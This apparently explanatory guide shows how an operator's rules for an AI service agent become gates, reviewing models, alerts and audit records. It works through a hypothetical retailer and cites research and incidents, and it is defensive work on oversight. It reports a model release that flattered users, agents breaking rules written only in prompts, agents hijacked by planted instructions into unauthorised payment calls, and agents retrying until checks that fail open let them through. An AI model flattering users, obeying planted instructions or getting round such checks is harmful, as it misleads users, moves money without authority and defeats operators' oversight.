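# Connecting an AI system's rules to logs and human review

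## The path from a written rule to a person's decision

An operator is the organisation that runs an AI system and answers for its use, whether or not it developed the underlying model. Operators write rules that state what the system may do, must not do, or may do only with a person's approval. For example, a bank may forbid its chat assistant to recommend particular shares, and a hospital may require a doctor to read every note that a model drafts. A rule takes effect only if some part of the running system detects the cases it covers, and many rules also depend on a person learning of the case in time to act.

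An operator can publish a rule, train a model on it and quote it to auditors, yet have nothing in the running system that would detect a breach or report it to anyone.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged such sycophancy, and OpenAI took the Spec into account when it designed its training rewards. Yet OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that no evaluation in the release process tracked the behaviour, so no check alerted the people who had the authority to act before the release. Some expert testers had remarked that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its standard test results were good and trial users liked it.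 OpenAI's monitoring worked better after the release. Staff watched early usage and user feedback, saw by the following Sunday that something was wrong, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had guidance on AI chat tools but no way to identify which medical records AI had helped to write, the VA Office of Inspector General found in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Staff could use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information, and VA leaders stressed the individual user's responsibility. Of 135 prompts that staff had shared in one internal application, 79 were clinical, mostly for drafting notes. The inspectors also searched the patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and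 found no mention of AI. This does not show that the tools caused no errors, because the form had no category for AI and a safety manager might file such a case under what happened to the patient. After the inspectors issued an interim warning in January 2026, the department made plans to add an AI category.

People in other fields also recommend safeguards that they don't use. Nearly all the security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) favoured having a model look up documents before it answers, to guard against invented answers, but only one reported doing it.

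### A retailer with two rules

Consider a hypothetical retailer; the company and every figure about it are invented. It sells household goods online, and its service agent (a language model that can look up orders, issue refunds and write to customers) handles 20,000 conversations a day, or about one every four seconds around the clock. The retailer rents the model from a developer and had no hand in its training. Two of its rules are:

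- Rule A: no refund above $500 without a person's approval.
- Rule B: a report of injury from a product reaches a person within one hour.

A program can apply Rule A correctly every time by comparing the amount with 500. A refund of exactly $500 needs no approval. Rule B needs judgement because a customer can report an injury without using the word. A customer who writes that the kettle's handle came off and she has held her wrist under the cold tap ever since has reported an injury, but one who complains that the price hurts has not.

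*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "hard" controls, which block an action or send it to a person, and "soft" controls, which produce a risk signal for further assessment, sometimes by a language model. Rule B has features of both, because the system needs judgement to recognise the injury but must then tell a person.

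The retailer's staff could not read every conversation. At two minutes each, a day's conversations would take about 670 hours to read, which would require more than 80 people working eight-hour shifts. Software has to select the cases, which then have to reach a person for a decision.

### The links, and what each passes on

The table follows one case under each rule from the wording to the effect on the system.

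| Link | What it passes on | Rule A: a refund of $640 | Rule B: a scalded wrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A condition to test, and the response if it holds | Above $500: hold for approval | Injury from a product: a person within one hour |
| Check | A verdict, with the facts behind it | Payment code compares 640 with 500 and holds the refund | A second model reads the conversation and marks a probable injury |
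| Record | A stored entry that other people and programs can find | Order, amount, rule, verdict, time | Conversation, product, rule, verdict, time of the customer's message |
| Alert | A message to a particular person or post, with a deadline | To the refunds desk | To the product-safety officer on duty |
| Reviewer | A finding on the case | The goods did arrive broken | The handle failed and hot water burned the customer |
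| Decision | An instruction within the reviewer's authority | Approve | Telephone the customer; stop selling the kettle |
| Effect | A confirmation, which goes back into the record | The payment goes out | The kettle disappears from the shop |

The payment code in the Rule A column is a gate, which is a check outside the model that can stop an action before it takes effect. The second model in the Rule B column is a reviewing model, which judges the first model's conversations. Escalation means transferring a case to a person, or from one person to someone with more authority.

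Information that one link drops often can't be recovered later. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about records. It considers rules that a program can test, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". When an auditor applies such a rule to a log, there are three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. One missing field is enough to cause the third result. If the retailer's log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether a person agreed to last month's $640 refund, however many other events it records.

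Someone must be assigned to receive the alert. In the playbook to its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the US standards institute, advises operators to define which functions and personnel are responsible for monitoring and incident response, and warns that unclear chains of command limit the whole effort. The reviewer also needs a decision right, meaning stated authority to approve, refuse, pause, shut down or report. A product-safety officer who can only recommend that the shop stop selling a kettle has less authority than is assumed in the table, and the kettle may stay on sale overnight.

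The last step, acting on the person's decision, is easy to leave out of a design. A decision such as "Stop selling the kettle" has to reach the software or staff that will carry it out, and someone has to check that it took effect. The operator should also store the decision and the reasons for it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* includes a record of approvals, rejections and the rationale for intervening among its example controls.

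The retailer must decide in advance what the system does if no reviewer answers in time. For Rule A, the system can keep the refund on hold, though the delay will annoy the customer. Holding achieves nothing under Rule B, so the system should send the alert to a second person before the hour runs out.

### Where an operator can put a rule

A rule can appear in a public usage policy, the model's training, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), program code outside the model, or a procedure for staff. These places differ in how firmly they bind the system, and most leave no evidence of what happened in a particular case.

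A usage policy is written for people. It may give the operator grounds to close an account, but publishing it does not change the software. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a related distinction by calling the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec describes how the model is intended to behave, while usage policies, monitoring and enforcement are other layers of the product.

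Training makes a behaviour more or less likely. OpenAI gives several reasons why its production models do not yet fully match the Spec. Training can lag behind the text, which usually aims up to three months ahead of current behaviour, and it can accidentally teach the wrong thing. It also cannot cover every rare situation that arises in mass use, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. An operator can measure how often a trained model keeps to a rule, and OpenAI published a set of test scenarios for that purpose. But a test score describes the model in general, so the retailer cannot use it to determine whether the agent handled a particular customer's injury report correctly.

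The system prompt is the easiest place to put Rule A, and the retailer could add it there in a minute. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, accept that such an instruction makes a breach less likely, but they object that nothing prevents the action if the model ignores the instruction, misreads it or follows contrary instructions planted in a document. Anthropic similarly tells users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that Claude treats their files of standing instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude follows long files less reliably, and if two instructions conflict, it may pick one arbitrarily. An archived copy of a prompt therefore shows what the operator told the model, but not what the model did.

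Anthropic points users to hooks for blocking an action whatever the model decides. Its guide describes hooks as commands that run at specific points in the agent's work, so that certain steps always happen. For decisions that require judgement, Anthropic also offers hooks in which a Claude model evaluates the condition. The retailer would need the same two kinds of check for its two rules.

Code that checks a model's action before it runs can write the record in the same step. Nian and colleagues compare inspecting a system before deployment, controlling it during execution and reconstructing events afterwards. They conclude that only control during execution can both observe live actions and create protected evidence of them. In their feasibility test, checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A customer waiting for a refund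 would not notice a delay that short, unlike the wait for a human approver.

Checks written in code have weaknesses too. Kaptein and colleagues point out that ordinary access control doesn't account for what the agent did earlier, and that an agent able to write and run programs could in principle bypass checks inside its own process. A gate can also block an action without logging anything, which protects the retailer's money but leaves the auditor no record of the block.

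A staff procedure produces evidence when it requires people to write something down, such as a ticket or a signed approval, and only as far as they comply. One participant in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* reported that employees forwarded data to private email accounts so they could use ChatGPT despite their employer's safeguards. An approval form would not have recorded this. Of the five places, only code outside the model can produce evidence of individual cases without relying on someone's diligence, and only if its builders included logging.

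Most rules still belong in more than one place. The retailer needs Rule A in the payment code, which stops the refund, and should also repeat it in the system prompt so that the agent does not promise a customer $640 that it cannot send. But the copies can diverge. If the finance department lowers the limit to $300 and someone updates only the prompt, the agent will cite the $300 limit while the payment code continues to release refunds of $450 without approval. *Policy Cards* (2025) identifies this drift as a danger when rules are scattered across policy documents, system configurations and code annotations. It proposes a single machine-readable specification of what to allow, deny or escalate, and what evidence the system must keep.

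### Before the action, after it, and across many actions

Rule A requires human review before the action. This suits actions that can wait and are hard to undo, and it is a common form of human oversight in official guidance. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, lists "significant checkpoints" that require human approval among the framework's measures.

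Kaptein and colleagues are wary of relying on approval alone. An approver judges one action when the agent proposes it, but earlier steps may already contain a breach. Many agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, and an attacker can steer an agent to the approval point through steps that each look harmless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat approval as a step that a policy requires, and the main task is deciding when to ask for it and what to show the reviewer. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its authors list a company, Kyvvu, as an affiliation, so the objections must be judged on their logic, which seems sound. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, summarising the Singapore framework, likewise recommends that organisations audit how effective their human approvals are and add automated monitoring.

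Under Rule B, the person can only step in after the injury has happened. The agent has proposed no action that a gate could hold, so the quality of the path depends on whether the system recognises the report and how fast the report reaches the person. NIST describes processes of this type, with real-time flagging of potential incidents and human adjudication of outcomes. Later review also suits actions that are easy to correct. The retailer could release every refund up to $500 immediately and have someone read a sample the next morning.

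Some breaches appear only when someone looks at several actions together. Reading a customer database and emailing an outside address are both routine, but Kaptein and colleagues note that an email sent after the database is read may carry confidential data out of the company. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) agrees that checks on individual actions are necessary but that some questions depend on the order of actions. At the retailer, two $300 refunds on the same order would each pass the check for Rule A but together exceed the limit. A gate that added up earlier refunds on the order could hold the second one, so checking for patterns can sometimes stop a breach before it happens.

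Other patterns appear across conversations with different customers. If five people in one week mention that the same kettle gets alarmingly hot, but none was burned, no single conversation falls under Rule B. Monitoring can connect the five only if every record includes the product number. The retailer must also decide in advance who receives that alert, because none of the conversations would have reached a reviewer on its own.

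## Turning a written rule into a check that runs

Under Rule A, no refund above $500 may be issued without a person's approval. A programmer implementing the rule has to ask whether the limit applies to each refund or to the whole order, whether store credit counts, and whose approval is valid, since "a person" could include the customer. If nobody at the retailer answers, the programmer will choose something reasonable, and the finance department may learn of that choice only from the accounts.

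### Rewriting the two rules

Most of these questions come up if the operator rewrites the rule under six headings. The trigger is the event that starts the check. The condition is what must be true for the rule to apply, and the evidence is the facts needed to test that condition and the source of each. The action is to allow, to block or to ask a person. The owner is responsible for the rule and may change it. The deadline is how long the person asked has to respond.

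For Rule A, the trigger is the agent's call to the refund function, before any money moves. The retailer decides that the condition should count everything refunded on the order, including store credit, to catch a large refund split into smaller ones. The evidence is the order number, the proposed amount, the earlier refunds and any approval. The agent supplies the order number and the amount, but the refund history and the approval should come from the retailer's own payment system. A customer may claim that a supervisor has already agreed, and the agent may pass this on in good faith. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) strictly requires that no part of the policy, including limits and lists of verified accounts, come from a model's output, because text that corrupts the agent's call could corrupt the policy too.

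Each message from a customer triggers the check for Rule B. Checking only at the end of the conversation would be simpler, but a conversation can stay open all afternoon, and the hour could run out before it ends. The condition is met by any message suggesting that one of the retailer's products has hurt a person, whoever is writing and whenever it happened. This includes a burn that a customer's neighbour suffered last winter, but not a near miss or an injured dog. "Reaches a person" also needs a definition, because an email can sit unread in an inbox, so the clock stops when the officer opens the case.

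These answers go into the retailer's traceability table, which links each rule to its check, record, alert, reviewer, deadline and test. The two entries are shown side by side here because each is too long for one line.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | No refund above $500 without a person's approval | A report of injury from a product reaches a person within one hour |
| Trigger | The agent calls the refund function | A customer's message arrives |
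| Condition | Refunds on the order, including this one, exceed $500, and no approval matches | The message suggests that a product has hurt a person |
| Evidence | Order and amount from the call; earlier refunds and approvals from the payment system | The conversation so far, the product number, the time of the message |
| Check | Gate in the payment code | Reviewing model |
| Action | Hold the refund and ask a person | Continue the conversation and ask a person |
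| Record | Order, amounts, verdict, approval, times | Message, product, verdict, time the officer opened the case |
| Alert and reviewer | Refunds desk | Product-safety officer on duty |
| Owner | Head of finance | Head of product safety |
| Deadline | Four working hours | One hour from the customer's message |
| Default on silence | The refund stays on hold and the desk's supervisor gets the case | A second officer gets the alert after 30 minutes |
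| If the check breaks | Hold the refund | Continue, queue the message and alert an engineer |
| Test | Propose $500, then $500.01, then two refunds of $300 | Send a made-up report of a scald that never mentions injury |

Some of this translates directly into software. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules about agents, in which every rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and an enforcement action. Their opening example pauses a bank transfer unless the recipient is a verified family member. Adapted to Rule A, it would look like this:

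```
rule @hold_large_refund
trigger IssueRefund
check
  order_refunds_exceed(500)
  !approved_by_refunds_desk
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

The rule takes effect if the agent is about to issue a refund and both conditions are true; the exclamation mark means "not". AgentSpec offers four general enforcement actions: stop the agent, ask the user, run another action that the developer has defined, or have the model re-examine its plan. The `user_inspection` action in the example would ask the wrong person to confirm, because the retailer's user is the customer who wants the money. The retailer would have to define its own action that sends the case to the refunds desk. Someone must also write `order_refunds_exceed` as an ordinary program function, which has to contain all the decisions about store credit and repeated refunds. The language has no field for an owner or a deadline, so the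 table is still necessary.

A language model can draft such rules. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write them for household-robot tasks. Of the rules' interventions, 95.56% were justified (precision), and the rules caught 70.96% of hazardous cases (recall). Later models may do better, but almost three in ten hazards is a lot to miss, and a missing rule raises no error message. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) compare a translated policy with its source in both directions, checking whether every written requirement has at least one formal rule and whether the written text justifies every formal rule. The retailer's finance head could do the same for Rule A in a few minutes.

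### Exact rules and rules of judgement

Rule A is an exact rule, so code can check it once the retailer has defined the rule's terms. A reviewing model or a person needs to check Rule B because it is a rule of judgement.

A list of words such as "injury", "burn", "hurt" and "hospital" would not check Rule B reliably. It would miss the customer with her wrist under the cold tap, who used none of those words, and it would flag the man who says the price hurts. Adding "wrist" and "tap" would catch her message, but it would also flag messages from people shopping for a watch or a kitchen tap.

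The same loss appears in more careful work. Palumbo and colleagues converted an airline policy into formal rules. The policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but their rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the exchange and does not tie it to a particular reservation. Once a customer has confirmed one change, the check therefore counts that confirmation for the next change too. Their retail rules are tighter because they tie a carried-over confirmation to the specific order.

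Exact rules can also stop harmless actions. Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 25 kinds of risky program, and the rules flagged 333 programs that an agent was about to run. The researchers read the flagged programs and let 58 run because they found no harm in them. Those 58 included all 24 programs flagged for unsafe deserialization (turning stored data back into live objects, which can run hidden code).

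Some violations contain nothing that an exact rule can match. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used *AgentSpec*'s rules as a baseline, checking recorded agent runs against three of them, which covered file deletion, data uploads and access to system files. The failures in those runs were different, such as an agent drifting from its role or quietly rewriting its goal. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built a formal monitor for coding agents at Google DeepMind. They acknowledge the same limit, writing that if an attack breaks no rule about the flow of data, no formal check can prevent it without making the agent less useful.

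An exact rule can still take earlier actions into account. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential file over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Their monitor allows the first upload and blocks the second because it tracks which files contain confidential data.

Many rules combine exact conditions with ones that need judgement, and the operator can separate the two. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a tool that converts a company policy into program code and a set of yes-or-no questions. The code works out dates, amounts and counts from stored records. A separate model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. If the rule is that the retailer refunds broken goods within 30 days of delivery, the code would check the dates and the model would judge whether the goods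 were broken.

The wording of the questions matters because a check can mistake missing information for an answer. When the developers converted a phone company's troubleshooting policy, one step was written as satisfied if the customer "is not traveling", and the check passed it even when nobody had asked about travel. They had to instruct the converter not to treat a condition as ruled out if the parties had never discussed it. Rule B has the same weakness. A customer who writes that the kettle sprayed boiling water across the kitchen hasn't said whether it hit anyone. The reviewing model therefore needs "not stated" as a possible answer, and the agent should ask the customer when the model returns it.

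*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a compromise in which a model only extracts facts and a fixed rule makes the decision. The retailer's reviewing model could fill in three fields (whether anyone was hurt, which product was involved, and whether the danger continues), and code would send every case to the safety officer unless the first field is "no". This makes the decisions consistent and easy to check later, but it doesn't correct a wrong answer in the first field.

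### A prompt, a reviewing model or a gate

The operator can put a check in the agent's prompt, in a reviewing model or in code outside the model.

| Place | Information available | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Whatever is in the agent's context | A few words of prompt | The agent overlooks it, misreads it or follows a planted instruction |
| Reviewing model | The conversation, the proposed action and any records the operator supplies | At least one more model call, and a delay | It misjudges, planted text misleads it, or it does not answer in time |
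| Gate in code | The details of the call and stored facts | Milliseconds | It applies a wrong rule exactly, or the action takes another route |

Palumbo and colleagues incidentally measured how well agents follow a rule that exists only in the prompt. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy. Both policies in their test forbid the agent to make more than one tool call at a time, but their gate did not enforce that rule and the benchmark did not score it. Agents broke it in about a third of the airline turns in which they used tools, and in about a fifth of the retail ones. The proportions were almost the same whether or not a gate enforced the other rules. This is a low-stakes rule, and models may follow rules about money more reliably. But Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' instruction files in which 84–96% of the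 security rules also had no matching control.

A reviewing model can understand the conversation, but the operator pays for every case it reviews. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, put the cost of a model that follows a whole service conversation at about $0.40 per conversation. The retailer has 20,000 conversations a day, so reviewing them all would cost $8,000 a day. A model that answers only one question about injuries should cost far less. The model in *Think Before You Act* assigns probabilities to fixed answers without writing any text, and asking it more questions about the same conversation does not raise the cost of a check.

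A reviewing model reads what customers and strangers have written, so those people can try to influence it. Nothing they write can change the result of an exact check that compares 640 with 500. Shah and Kathrotia point out that an exact check adds only some logging and comparison, while a model-based check gives an attacker something new to target.

A retailer that builds its agent on a standard framework may have to add the gate itself. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three let the developer choose which tools an agent may use, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy and blocked the call if it failed. An agent with permission to issue refunds could therefore issue one of any size. Stripe's toolkit lets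 the developer restrict the types of action and the scope of the access key, but within those limits it passes on the amount and customer that the model supplies.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed malicious call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's normal code ran it against a simulated payment system. A developer can add an approval step to these frameworks, but has to know that it is missing. The missing step matters more often with cheaper models, which a shop with 20,000 conversations a day has an obvious reason to choose. When attackers disguised their instructions as part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorised call in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models.

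Mellafe Zuvic works alone and proposes his own gate as the remedy, and the frameworks may have changed since the versions he read. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) finds that four frameworks run a hijacked agent's calls in their default configuration, though it adds that none of the four is presented as an authorisation system. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) cautions that a framework can support approvals without enforcing them.

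### A refund call, step by step

Palumbo and colleagues call their rule engine FORGE. Its rules are in Datalog, a database language in which every evaluation finishes and gives a single result. In simplified form, Rule A would be one line:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), OrderTotal(a, t), t > 500, not Approved(a).
```

The rule denies action *a* if *a* is a refund, the total refunded on the order, *t*, is above 500, and no approval for *a* exists. Suppose the agent proposes to refund $640 for a broken coffee machine.

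1. Code wrapped around the agent's tools suspends the call before it reaches the payment system, and identifies the message that led to it.
2. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links showing which earlier events may have influenced each one. The engine waits until the graph includes everything that led to this call.
3. The engine collects its facts. The call supplies the function, the order and the amount. Verified credentials show on whose authority the agent is acting. The graph shows no earlier refunds on the order and no approval.
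4. The engine works out everything that follows from the facts and the rules. The total is 640, which is above 500, and there is no approval, so it derives a denial.
5. A denial overrides any permission. FORGE blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent, which can then ask the refunds desk. If there had been no denial, an explicit permission would have released the call, and with neither, a default setting would have decided.
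6. A person at the desk approves the refund, and the approval enters the graph. The agent proposes the refund again, and this time the engine derives no denial.

The approval must name the order and the amount, or the agent could use it to release a larger refund afterwards. In another test, agents needed a supervisor's approval to query a drug database, and each approval covered only one session. When nothing enforced this rule, agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. When FORGE enforced it, FORGE blocked 40 attempts, the agents went back for approval, and all 15 final answers were still correct.

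Datalog treats any fact it cannot find as false, and the consequences depend on which fact is missing. If an approval goes unrecorded, the engine holds a refund that should have gone out. If an earlier refund goes unrecorded, the refund total is too low and the engine releases money it should have held. If the total itself is missing, the rule cannot produce a denial and the default setting applies. For payments, the default should therefore be to refuse, with a rule that permits refunds known to be within the limit.

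Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE will enforce a policy, provided that every relevant action passes through it and the facts it receives are accurate. If the retailer had a forgotten script that called the payment provider directly, the guarantee would no longer hold. They also say that the engine will permit an unsafe action if the policy permits it.

### When the check itself breaks

A check may be unable to finish because the reviewing model times out, a database goes offline, or an amount arrives in an unexpected format. The check fails open if the action goes ahead anyway, and fails closed if the action stops.

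Mellafe Zuvic designed his gate to fail closed, so that any error counts as a refusal, but an early prototype failed open. Many programming languages have a special value called "not a number", which can result from an impossible calculation. This value doesn't count as greater than 500, so a check that blocks refunds greater than 500 lets it through. His own suite of 48 hostile inputs exposed the mistake. He changed the gate to release a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the limit, and none of the 48 inputs got past the corrected version. The retailer should write Rule A in that form too.

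Failing closed suits a refund, which can wait and is hard to recover, but it would be a bad choice for Rule B. If the agent stopped talking to customers whenever the reviewing model was down, the woman with the scalded wrist would get no answer and her report would reach no one. The conversation should continue while the system stores the unchecked messages and alerts an engineer. If the fault lasts more than a few minutes, the retailer can use the crude word list instead and send whatever it catches to the safety officer, since a poor check is better than none when the deadline is an hour. Actions that reduce harm, such as taking a kettle off sale, should also go ahead when a check breaks.

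Some systems fail open by design. The tool in *Think Before You Act* sends a doubtful change back to the agent at most twice, then lets the next proposal through unchecked so that the agent never gets stuck. Kang and colleagues intercept one unauthorised change after each customer message, and they acknowledge that an agent that immediately tries again will succeed. Both designs keep a conversation moving, but neither would be acceptable for Rule A, because an agent that kept trying could pay out any amount.

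### What gates do to the agent's work

A common objection to gates is that an agent they repeatedly block will finish very little. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) attempted each task four times with the gate and four times without it, for 1,968 trials in each condition. The agents had the full written policy in their prompts in both conditions. The figures below are averages over the three models.

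| | Airline, prompt only | Airline, with gate | Retail, prompt only | Retail, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that succeeded | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Tasks that succeeded all four times | 58.0% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 74.6% |
| Mean time per trial | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | 63.8 s | 63.6 s |
| Mean model cost per trial | $0.257 | $0.266 | $0.256 | $0.261 |
| Calls blocked | – | 93, in 68 of 600 trials | – | 153, in 131 of 1,368 trials |

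The agents completed more tasks with the gate, mostly where it had blocked a call. In the 33 airline task-model pairs with at least one blocked call, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other 117, it stayed at 84.8%. The gate probably helps because a blocked agent learns what it did wrong while it can still correct it. About four in five trials with a blocked call still succeeded.

The gate's median decision time was less than a millisecond, so most of the extra time probably came from agents trying again. Results varied between models. Gemini took about 8% longer on airline tasks, and its success rate there fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. GPT-5.2's success rate rose the most, from 63.0% to 77.5%.

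The experiment gives no overall compliance rate. The blocked calls show how often agents tried to break a rule that had been converted into code, and the gate stopped those attempts before they became violations. The most common problem, in 85 calls, was acting without required information or consent, and 24 of the retail calls would have sent a refund to the wrong place. Benchmark success is a poor substitute for a compliance rate because the scoring depends mainly on the final state of the database. In 17 of the retail trials without a gate, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials received full marks. The researchers wrote several dozen rules for each of the two domains, so another operator should not expect the same gains from a first draft.

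Other gates have interfered more with permitted tasks. Kang and colleagues ran an existing tool, ToolGuard, which checks airline actions with fixed code. It raised the agent's score on requests it should refuse, from 86.5% to 96.9%, but the share of permitted changes the agent completed fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. Wang and colleagues' rules stopped every hazardous household task, and success on safe tasks fell less, from 58.62% to 54.26%. On two sets of coding tasks, the monitor built by Sistla and colleagues wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs whose effects it could trace.

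The breadth of the rule explains much of the variation. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. With no gate, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. One policy prohibited any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content. Under that policy, only 0.6% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. The drop in completed tasks is unsurprising, because an assistant that handles email reads mostly untrusted content. The other policy checked where the details of each action came from, such as whether the user had supplied the recipient's address. Under this policy, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks.

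So the objection is reasonable when applied to broad prohibitions, and a drop from 83.7% to 62.5% is still a large loss for many businesses. Rule A is much narrower. It affects only large refunds, the refusal message includes the agent's next step, and the main drawback is that the customer has to wait for the refunds desk.

### Rules about the order of a conversation

A gate works when there is an action to stop. Suppose the retailer adds a rule that the agent must tell a customer to unplug an overheating appliance before asking for photographs of it. The agent can break this rule without calling any function that a gate controls. By the time a gate checks the refund, the customer has already photographed the appliance while it was plugged in.

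Kang and colleagues prove more generally that even a perfect check can guarantee that an agent follows a procedure only if the check runs before every step where the agent could first go wrong. How much this matters depends on the business. In the τ²-bench policies, they count 54% of requirements as ordered steps for telecoms support, where agents diagnose faults and talk customers through repairs, compared with 4.7% for airlines and 3.6% for retail.

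PolicyGuide converts a written policy into a map of permitted steps before the agent goes into service. After each customer message, a reviewing model reads the conversation and moves forward from the customer's last saved position on the map to the first step the agent has not completed. It then sends the agent an instruction for that step. Ordinary code stores the position, so the system doesn't depend on a model to retain it.

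With GPT-5.4 as both agent and reviewer, the share of tasks that succeeded in all four trials rose from 0.42 to 0.62, averaged over the three domains. In telecoms it rose from 0.19 to 0.61. Nearly all of that gain came from following the whole procedure, because a reviewer that examined only the agent's changes to accounts reached 0.20. The gain in retail, from 0.596 to 0.614, was not statistically significant. Putting the same map in the agent's own prompt worked much less well, and on a smaller set of retail tasks it reduced success from 0.575 to 0.350.

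Kang and colleagues also checked whether telecoms agents had followed the required order as well as reached the right result. Only 17.5% of unguided runs passed both checks, compared with 56.2% of guided runs, in which a reviewer read every turn. PolicyGuide also lets the agent proceed when its reviewing model makes an error, and most of its instructions are advice that the agent can disregard. At $0.40 a conversation, the retailer would have little reason to use it for ordinary refunds, but it could reserve it for conversations about appliances that overheat, where the order of the steps affects safety.

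## Recording evidence that a reviewer or auditor can use

The payment code decides on a refund in milliseconds, but months later a customer may dispute the amount or an auditor may select the refund from a sample. By then the retailer may have changed the rule, the prompt and the model, so whoever investigates depends on what the system stored at the time of the decision.

### The fields, and one refund written out

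| Field | Question it answers | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Which agent, program or person acted? | Nobody can tell the agent's refunds from those that staff issued |
| On whose behalf | For whom did it act? | A refund that no customer requested looks normal |
| Action and arguments | What exactly did the agent propose? | The log shows a refund without its amount or destination |
| Rule and version | Which wording applied that day? | An auditor applies today's limit to last year's refund |
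| Model and prompt version | Which configuration produced the proposal? | Engineers cannot trace a run of errors to an update |
| Check's decision, with its facts | What did the check decide, and from what? | A faulty rule and a faulty input look the same |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | Who decided, and why? | Nobody can contest the decision or learn from it |
| Final effect | What happened in the end? | A refund that failed at the bank counts as paid |

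The compliance guidance that *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reviews asks for a similar list, plus the sensitivity of any data the agent read. It also advises operators to create the record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it once the work is finished. The retailer therefore stores each case as several entries, one from each system as it takes a step. This is the complete record of a $740 refund for a vacuum cleaner:

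```
case C-81447    (every entry carries this number)

entry 5101   payment code     4 March 2026, 10:02:14
  actor       service agent, conversation 20393
  for         customer 40417, signed in
  action      issue_refund
  arguments   order 71552; $740.00; to the original card
  facts       earlier refunds on order: $0.00; approval: none
  rule        A, version 3 (above $500.00 needs approval)
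  versions    model M-12; prompt 27; refund tool 9
  decision    hold, ask the refunds desk

entry 5102   alert service    10:02:15
  sent to     refunds desk, due in four working hours

entry 5163   refunds desk     10:44:02
  reviewer    employee 212, opened the case at 10:39:50
  decision    approve $740.00 on order 71552, one use
  reason      photo shows cracked casing; courier reported damage

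entry 5164   payment code     10:44:09
  action      issue_refund, same arguments, second proposal
  facts       earlier refunds: $0.00; approval: entry 5163, unused
  rule        A, version 3
  versions    model M-12; prompt 27; refund tool 9
  decision    release

entry 5165   payment code     10:44:12
  effect      payment provider accepted $740.00, reference P-93310
```

The rule's version matters when the finance department lowers the refund limit. If version 4 sets the limit at $300 from April, a $450 refund in March still complied, but an auditor who has only the current wording would report a violation.

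Operators can easily leave an action's arguments out of the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that AIMS, a draft internet standard on agent identity, includes the requested action in its minimum audit fields but not details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the agent issued a refund, but nobody could use it to check whether the agent followed Rule A.

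The approval comes from the refunds desk's own system because an agent's log of an approval proves little. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent's chat window logged a user's confirmation before an email went out. The firm's policy required a permission from the server that issues them, and the server had none for that email, so sending it broke the policy. Even a proper approval doesn't show what the approver understood.

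Limiting each approval to one use guards against repeated execution. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which one approval led to several executions after an agent retried or resumed from a crash. Preventing this required storing a count of how many times each approval had been used.

### Allowed actions and a shared identifier

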